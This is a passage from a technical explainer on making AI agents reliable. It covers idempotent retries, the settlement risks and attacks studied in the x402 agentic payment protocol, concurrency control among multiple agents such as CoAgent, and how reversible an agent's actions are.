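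All the services are simulated, and Li chose the shape of the long-tailed delay, so the 16 percent that remained after an hour's wait does not predict the rate for any real service. Li also added the tests of waiting and of keys on every write after settling the study's original plan. The two proofs don't depend on any of these choices.

### A procedure for uncertain writes

The harness can carry out most of this procedure without the model:

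1. **Create one key for each intention.** Before the first attempt, save a random key together with the exact request, such as "charge customer 118 $80 for invoice 52". Use this key for every attempt, even after a restart, and ignore any key that the model suggests. Create a new one only for a separate charge.
2. **Turn off automatic retries for writes without keys.** Many programming libraries repeat a failed request before the model sees the error. In LIMBO, this cut exactly-once success from 72 to 50 percent.
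3. **If the service honours keys, repeat the same request with the same key.** Stop before the key expires. If the service reports that the original is still running, wait and try again.
4. **Otherwise, read back from a strong source.** Search for an identifier that the agent placed in the record, such as the invoice number, because two different charges may have the same amount. If the charge is there, the agent can continue. If it is missing, repeat the request only if the source also confirms that the original has ended and cannot take effect later.
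5. **Wait only for a documented limit.** Count from the moment the agent sent the request and add the longest lag of the read. If the effect is still missing after that time, the agent can send the write again.
6. **In all other cases, report the outcome as unknown and escalate.** The report should include the request, the time it left and the results of each check, so that a person can ask the service's support staff. Until they have an answer, the harness should block any repeat of the write and any step that depends on it.

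The harness should also avoid giving the model false reassurance. Li's protective layer included a message that it would check before any identical retry. With that message, GPT-6 Sol asked the operator in only 3 percent of episodes with a late request, down from 12 percent, and its duplicate rate rose from 50 to 71 percent because the check could not detect a request in flight. A plain message such as "the outcome of this charge is unknown, and a check cannot rule out that it will still happen" avoids this problem.

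## Paying for web services before the payment has settled

An agent that buys data or computing time from a website expects a response within seconds, but the blockchain may take minutes to finalize its payment. The seller has to decide whether to deliver before then. x402, the busiest protocol for such purchases, leaves most of this decision to the seller's software.

The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase released x402 in May 2025. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in July that a new x402 Foundation with 40 members now maintains it. *Free-Riding the Agentic Web* (Ling, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites about 130 million transactions by May 2026, although monthly volume had fallen since late 2025. Nearly all payments use the stablecoin USDC, a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem for one dollar.

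### From quote to delivery

The protocol takes its name from the web's status code 402, "Payment Required". Suppose an agent buys a weather forecast for one cent:

1. **Quote.** The agent requests the forecast. The server replies with code 402 and its terms, which include the amount, the token, the blockchain, the receiving address and an expiry time.
2. **Signed payment.** The agent signs an authorisation to transfer one cent and repeats its request with the authorisation attached. The authorisation contains a nonce, a number that the token's contract accepts only once.
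3. **Verification.** The server forwards the authorisation to a facilitator, a service that deals with the blockchain on the server's behalf. The facilitator checks the signature and the agent's balance within milliseconds. No money moves.
4. **Settlement.** At the server's request, the facilitator submits the transfer to the blockchain. It also pays the network fee, as *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) explains.
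5. **Delivery.** The server returns the forecast with code 200, which means success.

The facilitator never holds the money, according to Cloudflare, and a server can do without one. But Ling and colleagues found that one operator settled payments for 195 of 263 active sellers on Base, Coinbase's rollup.

After step 3, the server has the equivalent of an uncashed cheque. The agent can still spend its balance elsewhere, and the transfer can still fail. Some servers deliver at this point anyway and settle afterwards. If their software treats a verified payment as a completed one, it is making a synchrony assumption.

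### The risk of delivering early

In *Five Attacks on x402 Agentic Payment Protocol* (May 2026), Li and colleagues call delivery after verification optimistic and delivery after *k* confirmations conservative. They derive a bound on the chance of unpaid delivery for each.

For conservative delivery with an honest facilitator, the chance is at most ε(*k*), the probability of a reorganisation at least *k* blocks deep. If the facilitator reports finality too early with probability μ, the chance is at least μ times the probability of a reorganisation, whatever *k* the server chooses. A server can avoid relying on the facilitator by reading the blockchain itself.

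For optimistic delivery, the chance is at least

*p* × Pr(*T* > Δ)

where *p* is the probability that the chain reverses the payment before it is final, *T* is the time until a block includes the payment, and Δ is the time from broadcast to delivery. If *p* is 1 percent and 80 percent of payments enter a block only after delivery, the seller goes unpaid in at least 0.8 percent of cases. The true figure is higher if agents also spend their balance before settlement.

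Li and colleagues simulated optimistic servers, which deliver before payment settles, with honest facilitators. The servers delivered without payment in up to 5.18 percent of cases, but this mostly reflects the 5 percent chance of reversal set for the simulation. The rate was 5.18 percent with an added delay of 400 milliseconds and 4.70 percent with 200 milliseconds, a difference that could be chance with 5,000 requests per setting. The researchers saw no natural reorganisations on the public test network they used, so the real rate remains unknown.

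Waiting reduces the risk but takes time. With a new block every two seconds, the median delay was 6.0 seconds for three confirmations and 25.1 seconds for twelve. Li and colleagues recommend at least three confirmations on Base for purchases under $1 and at least twelve for those above $10. They assume that the risk shrinks exponentially with each block, but counting blocks gives little protection on a rollup such as Base. For an expensive purchase, the seller should wait for the *finalized* level instead.

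### Several deliveries for one payment, or none

The more serious weakness is that a server may deliver every time it receives a copy of a payment authorisation, even though the blockchain accepts each authorisation only once. This can happen without a reorganisation. Li and colleagues sent 1,000 simultaneous copies of one payment to a live service on a test network. In the worst round, the service delivered 248 times for a single settlement of $0.001.

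*Exploiting the Two-Phase Gap in the x402 Protocol for Autonomous AI Payments*, a poster by Hwang and Choi at the 2026 NDSS security symposium, suggests that many sellers already avoid delivering more than once for a single payment. Hwang and Choi sent ten copies of a payment to each of seven public services. Five delivered only once. One delivered four or five times, and another between two and ten times, although the blockchain recorded one settlement in every round.

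An agent can also pay and receive nothing. Anyone who sees the signed authorisation on its way to the server, such as a proxy operator, can submit it to the blockchain before the facilitator does. The seller still gets the money, but the facilitator's attempt fails because the nonce has been used, and the server returns another 402. Li and colleagues confirmed this on a live test service.

An ordinary delay can have the same effect. Ling and colleagues note that if the facilitator's timeout is shorter than the chain's confirmation time, the facilitator reports a failed settlement while the transaction is still pending. The transaction may then go through. Figment, which runs a facilitator, has one error code for a transfer that has already settled on the chain and another for a transfer that Figment broadcast but that did not confirm. Software should treat the outcome of the unconfirmed transfer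 as unknown.

The old authorisation then works like an idempotency key, so the agent can safely send it again but may pay twice if it signs a new one. The agent can also check whether the old one was used, because the USDC contract on Base records an event whenever it uses an authorisation. Before signing a new one, a careful agent waits until the old one has expired and then checks a finalized block from after the expiry time. If the contract had not used the authorisation by then, it never will. This can take more than 13 minutes on Base, so for a one-cent forecast it makes more sense to risk paying twice.

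### Which layer is responsible

Ling and colleagues set out five conditions, or invariants, that every x402 purchase should meet:

- The seller delivers only if the blockchain confirms a payment from this buyer to this seller.
- The payment covers the agreed price.
- The payment is valid only for the resource that the buyer requested.
- Each authorisation buys one delivery.
- Expensive work starts only once the chain has confirmed the payment or locked the money.

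They then tested official software and a production service, using their own accounts, and found four classes of flaw. They traced each flaw to the protocol, an SDK (a ready-made software library), or a deployment. Protocol flaws affect every correct implementation, SDK flaws are ones another library could avoid, and deployment flaws come from how an operator set up its service.

| Flaw | Layer | Result in tests |
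|---|---|---|
| A payment for one resource also opens another at the same price | Protocol | Worked in 100 of 100 rounds |
| Simultaneous copies of one payment each bring a delivery | SDK | Two deliveries for one payment in 6% of 50 rounds |
| Many requests draw on the same spending limit | Protocol | 50 requests served, 4 paid |
| The service accepts requests faster than it can settle them | Deployment | 50 requests served, 5 paid |

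The spending-limit flaw affects a payment scheme called *upto*, in which the buyer approves a maximum and the seller charges for actual use afterwards. The scheme suits AI models priced by the token, because nobody knows the price until the answer is complete. In the test, all 50 requests were checked against the same limit before any of them had reduced it. *Upto* is still rare, with 39 listings in the public catalogue that Ling and colleagues examined.

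The resource flaw is much more widespread. The buyer's signature covers the seller, the amount and the expiry time, but not the resource, so a payment meant for one resource could be used for another at the same price. In the catalogue, 38 percent of hosts offered several resources at the same price. The seller still receives the right amount, so the swap usually does harm only when the resources differ in some other way, for example if one is sold out or restricted. Ling and colleagues counted hosts whose set-up could allow the swap, but did not test whether each one did.

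### Remedies and their delay

Most of the remedies that these studies propose cost far less time than waiting for confirmations.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| Claim the payment's identifier before delivery | Several deliveries for one payment | About 12 milliseconds |
| Include the requested resource in the signature | Use of a payment for a different resource | Negligible, but buyers and sellers need a new signing format |
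| Do the work but hold back the result until settlement | Free use of the result | Median of 1.1 seconds on Arbitrum |
| Lock the maximum price in escrow before starting work | Unpaid work | One blockchain transaction before the work starts |

The server must claim the identifier in a single atomic step, like compare-and-swap, and all of the seller's servers must share the same record. Otherwise two copies of a payment can pass the check on different machines. As with an idempotency key, the server should save its response and return it if the agent repeats the request.

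Holding back the result removes the incentive to cheat, but the seller still loses the computing time if the payment fails. Escrow avoids that loss by moving the buyer's money to a contract before the work begins. Afterwards, the contract pays the seller the actual price and returns the rest to the buyer. A blockchain reorganisation can remove the first transfer, so the seller has to decide how many confirmations to wait for before starting work. In a long session, the seller can wait once for a deposit that covers hundreds of requests.

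When a model streams its answer, Ling and colleagues settle the payment every 1,000 tokens and stop streaming if a settlement fails. This limited the loss from an interrupted answer to $0.001. Periodic settlement, rate limits and adjusted prices together added 28 milliseconds to a typical one-second request, not counting the settlement time. None of 500 attacks succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.6 percent.

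### When early delivery makes sense

For tiny payments, optimistic delivery is often the better choice. Suppose the forecast sells for one cent and costs the seller a tenth of a cent to produce. If waiting for confirmations drives away one customer in a hundred, the seller loses 1 percent of its 0.9-cent profit, or 0.009 cents per request. By the earlier rule *p* < *d*/(*L* + *d*), optimistic delivery is better as long as fewer than about 8 percent of payments fail. For a $30 report that costs $20 to produce, the threshold is 0.5 percent.

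Buyers also benefit from not waiting for settlement. An agent that makes 100 purchases in a row would spend 10 minutes waiting for three confirmations each time, or 42 minutes for twelve, and the first results would be getting old by the end. Li and colleagues accept that cheap responses may need few confirmations, and a vendor's guide, PolicyLayer's *What is the x402 Settlement Flow?*, describes serving them straight after verification.

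The calculation assumes that a failed payment costs the seller one forecast. If a server delivers 248 times for one payment, it spends about 25 cents to earn one cent. A seller that delivers early should still claim the identifier first and limit how much each customer can owe at once.

### What has changed in x402

The x402 project has since added batch settlement, a scheme for frequent small payments. According to x402's documentation, the buyer deposits money in an escrow contract and signs a voucher with each request. Each voucher replaces the one before it and covers the total so far. After 300 one-cent requests, the seller has a voucher for $3.00 and can redeem it in one transaction. The seller can wait once, for the deposit to become final, and then deliver each forecast immediately.

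The remaining risk is that the buyer withdraws the deposit before the seller redeems the voucher. In x402's sample configuration, a withdrawal takes 24 hours and the seller's software redeems vouchers every 60 seconds, so a seller would have to be offline for a day to lose much.

Circle, the company that issues USDC, also settles in batches. In its example, Alice pays Bob 10 USDC. Her available balance falls from 100 to 90 as soon as she submits the authorisation, but Bob's stays at zero until the batch settles. If Bob's agent counts the 10 USDC as available before then, it may promise money it cannot yet spend.

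Protection against duplicates remains optional in x402. Its documentation index lists a payment identifier that lets clients retry safely as an extension. According to a comparison published by MPP, a rival protocol from Stripe and Tempo Labs, x402 also leaves the link between payment and request to the chosen scheme and extensions, while MPP includes it in the core. In March 2026, x402's developers added a cache for the Solana blockchain that keeps a record of pending payments for 120 seconds. Ling and colleagues call this a partial fix and propose a similar lock for Ethereum-type chains.

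Binance's *Change Log* records that its facilitator dropped the *confirmations* field from its new interface in May 2026 to conform to version 2 of x402. This makes conservative delivery harder, because a server that uses this interface and wants to wait for *k* confirmations has to get the number from the blockchain.

### Naming the states of a payment

The base specification defines three messages: the quote, the signed payment and the response. *x402-lifecycle-fsm* (2026), a proposed addition, notes that the specification does not define the states a payment passes through before and after these messages. Several other proposals try to define these states, but none is an adopted standard.

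*Categorical Settlement Attestation Format for Agentic-Payment Flows* (Hopley, 2026) proposes signed records with three possible states. PENDING_FINALITY means a block includes the payment, SETTLED means the payment is final enough for the record's issuer, and REVERSED means a settled payment no longer stands. This is much better than a plain "success", because an agent can see that it still has to wait. But one issuer may require a single confirmation for SETTLED while another requires finality, and the format deliberately leaves out the number of confirmations. It also has no state for a payment that the facilitator has submitted but no block includes yet, the case in which timeouts cause the most confusion.

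Das (2026), in *A Signed Instruction Is Not Settlement*, also covers that earlier stage for bank and card payments. The software that moves the money first marks the permission as used and the payment as pending, then makes the payment, then marks it as posted. If the software restarts after a crash and finds the payment marked as pending, it needs to check whether the payment is final before trying again.

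Purchases such as flights need a longer sequence, because the seller delivers hours or days after the buyer commits the money. Mohammadkhani, Khekade and Kakkad (2026), in *Agentic Settlement Protocol*, a company's design that nobody has yet measured in use, hold the money in escrow until the seller has issued the ticket. If the hold expires first, the buyer can take the money back. The seller therefore has to stop issuing tickets some time before the expiry. The margin is

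*M* = *T*ₛ + *T*ᵢ + *T*_f + *δ*

where the terms are the time to submit the claim for the money, the time until a block includes it, the time from then until it is final, and the possible difference between clocks. If these are 1, 2, 16 and 1 minutes and the hold expires at 18:00, the seller must not issue a ticket after 17:40. The escrow contract enforces the deadline by rejecting any claim for a ticket with a later issue time.

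## Working on the same data as other agents

A guard protects one write against changes to the facts it checks. But when several agents work on the same data, the combined result can be wrong even if each agent does its own task correctly. Database researchers have classified such failures since the 1970s, but their usual remedies work poorly for agents.

### Transactions and serializability

A transaction is a group of reads and writes that a database treats as one unit. Either the transaction commits and all its writes take effect, or the database rolls it back and none of them do.

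Transactions that run at the same time are serializable if the result is the same as if they had run one at a time in some order. If two agents try to book the last seat on a flight, either may get it, but not both. Serializability covers whole groups of reads and writes, unlike strong consistency, which covers single ones.

*A Critique of ANSI SQL Isolation Levels* (Berenson, Bernstein and colleagues, 1995) describes a graph test for serializability. Two transactions conflict if they use the same data item and at least one writes it. For each conflict, an arrow runs from the transaction that used the item first to the one that used it second. If the arrows form a loop, the execution is not serializable, because no one-at-a-time order of the transactions fits every arrow.

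An anomaly is a failure that cannot happen when transactions run one at a time. The table shows four of them, with one line per agent and time running from left to right.

| Anomaly | Agent | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty read | A | Sets stock to 500 | | Rolls back | |
| | B | | Reads stock of 500 | | Promises 20 units to a customer |
| Non-repeatable read | A | Reads price of $40 | | Reads price of $55 | |
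| | B | | Sets price to $55 and commits | | |
| Lost update | A | Reads stock of 100 | | | Writes 130 |
| | B | | Reads stock of 100 | Writes 120 and commits | |
| Write skew | A | Reads that servers 1 and 2 are running | | Stops server 1 | |
| | B | | Reads that servers 1 and 2 are running | | Stops server 2 |

In the dirty read, agent B promises goods based on a record that was never committed to the database. In the non-repeatable read, agent A may quote $40 in an email and then put $55 on the invoice.

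In the lost update, A has received 30 units and B has received 20, so the stock should be 150, but A's write erases B's. The graph has a loop because A read the stock before B changed it and wrote to it after B did.

Write skew is harder to detect than one agent overwriting another's change. Suppose two agents manage two servers, at least one of which must keep running. Each agent sees that both servers are running and stops one, but they stop different ones, so neither server is left running. Because the agents changed different servers, comparing their writes reveals no conflict.

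### Isolation levels

Databases let developers choose an isolation level, which determines which anomalies can occur. The SQL standard has four levels, and Berenson and colleagues defined a fifth, snapshot isolation. Under snapshot isolation, a transaction reads the data as it stood when the transaction began. When the transaction tries to commit, the database rejects it if another transaction has since committed a change to an item it also wrote. This prevents lost updates but allows write skew, because in write skew the two agents write different items.

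The last column covers phantoms, which occur when one transaction searches for all records that meet a condition and another then adds a record that also meets it.

| Isolation level | Dirty read | Non-repeatable read | Lost update | Write skew | Phantom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read uncommitted | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
| Read committed | No | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |
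| Snapshot isolation | No | No | No | Possible | Sometimes |
| Repeatable read | No | No | No | No | Possible |
| Serializable | No | No | No | No | No |

The definitions behind this table amount to rules about locks, but not every database uses locks. Adya's *Weak Consistency* (1999) redefines the levels with graphs, so they also apply to databases that let transactions run without locks and check for conflicts afterwards.

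Adya noted that every commercial database offered isolation levels weaker than serializability, and that some did not offer serializability at all. Weaker levels can let a database run more transactions at once, but in Adya's simulations serializability reduced performance only slightly, even when transactions conflicted often.

Many databases still default to a weak isolation level. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) lists read committed as the default in Oracle, PostgreSQL and SAP HANA. MySQL's default was called repeatable read, but Warszawski and Bailis could still produce lost updates with it. Oracle and SAP HANA offered nothing stronger than snapshot isolation. *Developer's Responsibility or Database's Responsibility?* (Cheng, Han and colleagues) examines 93 real bugs in database applications and traces such bugs to the weak isolation levels at which many of these applications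 run.

### Races that attackers can exploit

Attackers can easily cause overlaps that rarely happen in ordinary use. In March 2014, an attacker sent thousands of simultaneous transfer requests to Flexcoin, a Bitcoin exchange. The requests passed the balance check before the exchange had updated the balance. The attacker emptied the exchange, and it shut down.

Warszawski and Bailis searched 12 popular online-shop programs for similar flaws. They recorded the database commands that ordinary purchases produced, then used their tool to find which anomalies could arise if the requests overlapped. They confirmed each flaw by attacking their own copy of the program. In eight cases, they first added a 200-millisecond delay between the program and its database.

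Warszawski and Bailis found 22 race flaws in online shopping programs, and only one program had none. Nine flaws corrupted stock counts, eight let a customer spend a gift card more than once, and five let a customer add goods during checkout without paying for them, such as ordering a laptop while paying only for a pen. About two million websites used these programs, though the study did not test whether individual shops had fixed the flaws. *RACEDB*, by Chen, Kwon and Lee, still describes such races as a significant security threat.

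Only five of the flaws came from a weak isolation level. The other 17 would remain even in a serializable database, because the programs did not put the check and the update in the same transaction. Agents have the same problem because each tool call is usually a separate transaction. Even if the database protects every call, the data can change between the call that checks it and the call that updates it.

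### A repair and a copy that crossed

Lyu and colleagues, who built the coordination system CoAgent, measured such a failure on a live Kubernetes cluster. A faulty update had left three services on a bad image, which is the packaged program that a service runs. Agent A had to find and repair every affected service. Agent B had to prepare a canary for one of them, named geo. A canary is a trial copy that later receives a small share of real traffic, and this one had to run the same image as geo. The agents' steps interleaved as follows:

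1. A listed the services and found three with the bad image.
2. B read geo's image, which was still the bad one.
3. B created the canary with that image.
4. A repaired the three services on its list.

Both agents reported success. The canary was not running yet, so it raised no alarm, and the bad image would have reached real traffic at the next release.

If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired image, and if B had gone first, A would have found the canary as a fourth service to repair. Either way, the canary would have ended up with the good image, so the measured result matches neither order. The graph has a loop because A listed the services to repair before B created the canary, and B read geo's image before A repaired it.

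Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have acted the same way, since every read was correct at the time. This is convincing for B, but A's final check listed the canary, and A decided it was outside the incident. A more careful agent might have asked about it.

### Separate write areas and merging

Some tools for coding agents assign each agent a different set of files to edit. The agents in the canary case already did the equivalent, since A changed only existing services and B only created a new one. Separate write areas prevent lost updates, but they don't limit what agents read, and B's mistake came from a read.

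Other tools give each agent its own copy of the files and merge the copies at the end with Git, the standard system for tracking versions of code. Git detects edits that collide in the text. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2027) gives an example of write skew in code that Git misses. One agent finds no references to a definition and deletes it. Another agent sees the definition and adds a reference to it in a different file. The edits merge without a conflict, and the program breaks.

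Tests after the merge may catch the error, if they cover that part of the program. But nobody can make a private copy of a live cluster, let the agent work on it for an hour and merge the result back.

Separate copies are still useful for code. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper that calls for concurrency control in multi-agent systems, cites an experiment with a system called CAID. Agents with separate copies scored 63.3 percent. Agents sharing a workspace without isolation scored 55.5 percent, which was worse than the 57.2 percent scored by a single agent.

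### Why locking and retrying suit agents badly

Databases commonly enforce serializability in one of two ways. Under two-phase locking, a transaction takes a shared lock on everything it reads and an exclusive lock on everything it writes, and usually holds them until it commits. Several transactions can hold a shared lock on the same item, but an exclusive lock rules out any other lock. Under optimistic concurrency control, a transaction takes no locks and keeps its writes in a private buffer. Before it commits, the database checks whether another transaction has changed anything it read. If so, the database discards the transaction's work and restarts it.

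Both methods are wasteful with agents, because agents take minutes and read far more than they change. When Lyu and colleagues ran the canary case with locks, the two agents soon blocked each other. A needed to change geo, which B had read, and B needed to add a service to the group that A had listed. The software broke the deadlock by undoing B's work and making B start over, and B spent about 21 seconds suspended. With optimistic control, B began by reading the whole cluster, so A's repairs invalidated B's work. B discarded about 32 seconds of work, although only the canary's image was wrong.

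The waste grows with the length of the task. In the earlier example of a 45-minute task that depends on 200 files, an agent that checks only at the end and restarts after any change would need 2.4 attempts on average, or about 110 minutes. Berenson and colleagues warned in 1995 that snapshot isolation was probably a poor choice for long updates that compete with short ones, because another update is likely to write the same data first.

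Both methods also assume that the system can hide or reverse unfinished work. An agent debugging a cluster has to apply a change and watch its effect before choosing the next step, so it cannot keep the change in a private buffer.

### CoAgent's protocol

CoAgent lets agents run at the same time and uses the model's own judgement to limit the damage from a conflict. An agent can often tell that a change does not affect its plan, or that it affects only one action. The protocol works as follows:

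1. CoAgent ranks the agents before they start. The final result should equal a run in which they worked one at a time in that order.
2. When an agent reads an item, CoAgent includes changes by agents ranked before it and leaves out changes by agents ranked after it. For a file, CoAgent can supply an older saved copy.
3. Writes take effect immediately. If an agent changes something that a later-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the later agent's context. That agent decides whether the change matters and repairs only the actions that depended on the old value.
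4. If two agents write to the same item in the wrong order, CoAgent undoes the later-ranked agent's write and restores the ranked order.

The fixed ranking prevents an endless exchange of notices. Suppose *x* and *y* are both 8, one agent must set *x* to half of *y*, and the other must set *y* to half of *x*. If each agent reacted to the other's changes, they would keep halving both numbers forever. With a ranking, the first agent sets *x* to 4 and ignores the second agent's changes. The second sets *y* to 2 and stops, just as if it had waited for the first to finish.

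The fourth step is possible because every tool that changes something registers an inverse in advance. A tool that deletes a database saves the contents first, because they couldn't be reconstructed later. Emails and payments have no inverse, so CoAgent holds them until every earlier-ranked agent has finished.

In the canary case, A had the first rank. When A repaired geo, CoAgent notified B, which reread geo's image and corrected the canary with a single command. B finished the correction 6.4 seconds after A's repair and kept the rest of its work.

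### Results on ten conflicting workloads

Lyu and colleagues took five office tasks and five Kubernetes tasks from existing benchmarks and, for each, designed a conflicting task for a second agent. They ran every pair ten times under each method with DeepSeek V4 Flash, and counted a run as correct only if its result matched that of running the two tasks one after the other, in either order.

| Method | Time in the canary case | Mean speed on ten workloads | Mean token cost |
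|---|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 50.2 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds, wrong result | About 1.5 | About 1 |
| Two-phase locking | 53.1 seconds | 1.04 | Higher |
| Optimistic control | 63.7 seconds | 0.93 | 1.83 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | 1.4 | 1.15 |

Uncoordinated agents were correct in only 13 percent of runs, but every pair was built to conflict, so this figure doesn't show how often agents fail in practice. Locking caused 0.81 deadlocks per run and optimistic control caused 0.95 restarts per run. With either method, these delays used up nearly all the time saved by working in parallel. CoAgent kept most of that saving, and its correctness was within about 5 percent of that achieved by running the agents one at a time.

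The remaining errors came from the model, which misjudged whether a notice mattered in 5 of 100 runs. CoAgent's proof of serializability holds only if this never happens. If every conflict carried the same 5 percent risk, a job with ten conflicts would go wrong about 40 percent of the time. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, agents that received only an alert about a changed file still gave many wrong answers. CoAgent's notices include the new value, which probably helps.

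The proof also assumes that every action goes through a tool that declares what it reads and writes, but agents prefer the command line, which does not. CoAgent therefore has a second agent, the ToolSmith, which builds tools with these declarations on request and may inspect the system but not change it. Over 71 Kubernetes tasks it built 25 tools, and all 12 that made changes had a working inverse. The agent with these tools solved 63 tasks, while one with an ordinary command line solved 45. Much of that gain was unrelated to concurrency and came from the list of tools, which showed the agent what to check.

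### Machine-checked detection

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies in Multi-Agent Large Language Model*, approaches the problem from the other side, with software that finds anomalies in a record of what agents did. Khan lists five:

- Stale generation: an agent reads a trip date of 14 June, the user changes it to 21 June while the model is writing, and the agent books the old date.
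- Phantom tool: a tool that the agent planned to use is no longer available when it acts.
- Causal cascade: an agent builds on another agent's plan, which that agent then withdraws.
- Tool-effect reordering: the effects of several tool calls occur in a different order from the one the system committed to.
- Split view: agents read different replicas and get different answers.

For the first four, a proof checker confirmed that Khan's detectors flag exactly the cases that meet the formal definition. The proof covers the code and the definitions, but it assumes that the model always produces the same output from the same input. Real models' outputs vary, so an agent that had read the new date might still have written the old one, and there is no way to tell from the record whether it would have.

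Khan also reproduced a lost update in released software, ByteDance's agent application deer-flow. In tests with GPT-4o, stale generation occurred in 1, 35 and 100 percent of sessions, depending on the workload. Khan designed the 1 and 100 percent workloads to produce those results, so the figures do not measure how common stale generation is.

Prevention with a form of optimistic control used about 8 percent more tokens on one workload, and locking used up to 2.3 times as many. Optimistic control added much more overhead in CoAgent's experiments, probably because each retry repeated the agent's whole task, while a retry in Khan's model repeats one read, one piece of generated text and one write. Splitting long tasks into short steps that commit separately should therefore reduce the overhead of retries, but nothing then protects the facts carried from one step to the next.

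### How many coordination failures are concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures that look like poor communication are really concurrency failures. For example, if one agent broadcasts a plan and another sends a correction, a third may start on the original plan before the correction arrives. They cite a taxonomy in which "inter-agent misalignment" accounts for 36.9 percent of failures, and they attribute those failures to stale reads and inconsistent data. They also cite Silo-Bench, a benchmark in which 37.2 percent of failures were premature submissions and 29.9 percent were failures to agree.

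The percentages do not establish the cause. Khan reads the same taxonomy in the opposite way, as a record of reasoning and coordination failures. On this reading, concurrency hardly appears because current benchmarks rarely make agents compete for the same data. Premature submission is also a doubtful example. An agent that submits before the others have finished would do the same if the agents ran one at a time and it went first, so serializability alone would not prevent the error, and the agent would also need an instruction to wait.

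Mraz and colleagues provide more direct evidence from four coding tasks, which they ran with different amounts of coordination. In the easiest task, agents repaired earlier faults even without coordination, and finished up to 2.4 times faster. In two others, the plans were defective regardless of the order of work. Coordination clearly decided the outcome only in the fourth task, which had a plan written by people. The code worked when the plan's steps were run in sequence but broke when they were run in parallel. A corrected plan that accounted for shared data also worked, and was 1.23 times as fast as running the steps in sequence.

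Four tasks are too few to estimate a rate, but the method is useful. A team can run the same tasks one at a time, in different orders, from the same starting point. If the failure appears in every order, concurrency did not cause it, so locks or notices will not fix it.

Another objection is that better models will notice conflicts and settle them in conversation. Yang and colleagues reply that conflicts become nearly certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model is. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if each pair has a 2 percent chance of a conflict, the chance of at least one is 60 percent. Their argument applies only to agents that share data that can change, and they accept that agents with separate inputs face less risk.

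Mraz and colleagues agree that software outside the model should track conflicts, but doubt that full serializability suits long tasks in which agents start other agents. They would set different rules for each kind of resource and let agents repair some conflicts afterwards. Running a small number of agents one at a time may be enough. In CoAgent's tests, this gave the most reliable results, used the fewest tokens, and took only 1.4 times as long as CoAgent.

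## Undoing actions, and living with reversals by others

An agent that checks its premises and coordinates with other agents will still make mistakes, and how much harm each one does depends on whether the agent can undo it. The agent also has to be ready for cases where it decides correctly and somebody else reverses the result weeks later.

### Four classes of action

Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort an agent's actions into four classes:

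- Idempotent actions leave the outside world unchanged, such as reading a file. Elsewhere the word has a wider meaning, which is that repeating an action has no further effect.
- Reversible actions have an exact inverse. An agent that creates a file can delete it again.
- Compensable actions have no exact inverse, but a further action leads to an acceptable result. An agent can cancel a ticket for a fee, or correct a wrong email with a second one.
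- Irreversible actions have no acceptable remedy. Deleting the only copy of some data is an example.

The class determines how certain an agent should be before it acts. Under the act-or-wait rule, acting now is better if the chance of a bad outcome is below *d*/(*L* + *d*). If the agent can undo the action, *L* is the cost of undoing it. Suppose an agent is planning a trip that a manager may still refuse, and waiting for approval will add $5 to the price.

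| Class | Action | Loss if the manager refuses | Act now if the chance of refusal is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idempotent | Look up hotel prices | $0 | 100% |
| Reversible | Add the trip to a calendar | $0.10 of computing time | 98% |
| Compensable | Book a room with a $45 cancellation fee | $45 | 10% |
| Irreversible | Book a non-refundable room | $495 | 1% |

The third row applies only if the cancellation is certain to work. If there is a 10 percent chance that it fails and the traveller owes the full $495, the average loss rises to $90 and the threshold falls to about 5 percent.

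*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sorts actions into five classes by how reversible they are and suggests a default policy for each. The agent may act freely if the action changes nothing. If it can restore the earlier state exactly, it may act and then notify somebody. For compensable actions, it should ask first or stay within an approved budget. If recovery would need a person or an outside process, it should ask every time. It should never take an irreversible action on its own. The classes do not measure harm, because a compensable action can do serious damage before anybody compensates for it.

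Zhai and colleagues point out that a better model cannot unsend an email, so how hard an action is to undo depends on the tools. Developers can make undoing easier by adding cancellation functions and moving irreversible steps to the end of a task.

### A saga that fails at the third step

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) deals with database transactions that run so long that they block other users' work. It proposes splitting such a transaction into a sequence of short ones, called a saga, and letting other transactions run between them. The database guarantees that either every step completes or compensating transactions make up for the steps that were completed.

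Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a rental car as a saga:

1. The agent books the flight. The harness saves the confirmation number and the call that would cancel it.
2. The agent books the hotel, and the harness saves the same details.
3. The agent tries to book a car, and the rental company rejects the request because it has none left.
4. The harness cancels the hotel.
5. The harness cancels the flight, and the airline keeps a $50 fee.

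The harness works backwards through the steps because later ones may depend on earlier ones. The customer ends up with no bookings but has paid $50, so the saga has reached an acceptable state rather than the original one.

The rejection in step 3 has to be definite. After a timeout, the car request may still be pending, and if the agent cancels too early, there will be no booking to cancel yet.

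The order of the steps also affects the cost. If cars are unavailable one time in five, booking the flight first costs an average of $10 in cancellation fees. Booking the car first avoids those fees and costs nothing extra if the rental company allows free cancellation.

### Guesses and apologies

In *Building on Quicksand*, Helland and Campbell (2009) apply similar reasoning to whole businesses. A computer that holds one copy of the data has only the information that has reached it, which they call its memories. Any action based on those memories is a guess. If later information shows that the guess was wrong, the business has to apologise, for example by rebooking a passenger or refunding a customer.

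They recommend sending such cases to a person first, and writing software for the common ones if that becomes too expensive. They also recommend guessing more carefully when the stakes are higher. A bank might use local records to clear a cheque for less than $10,000, but consult every copy of the data for a larger one. A bookshop can promise a Harry Potter novel based on a rough stock count, but not its only Gutenberg Bible.

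An agent's developers can therefore ask before launch what the apology for each action would be, who would make it and what it would cost. If nobody can answer, the action belongs in the irreversible class for now.

### What compensation does not restore

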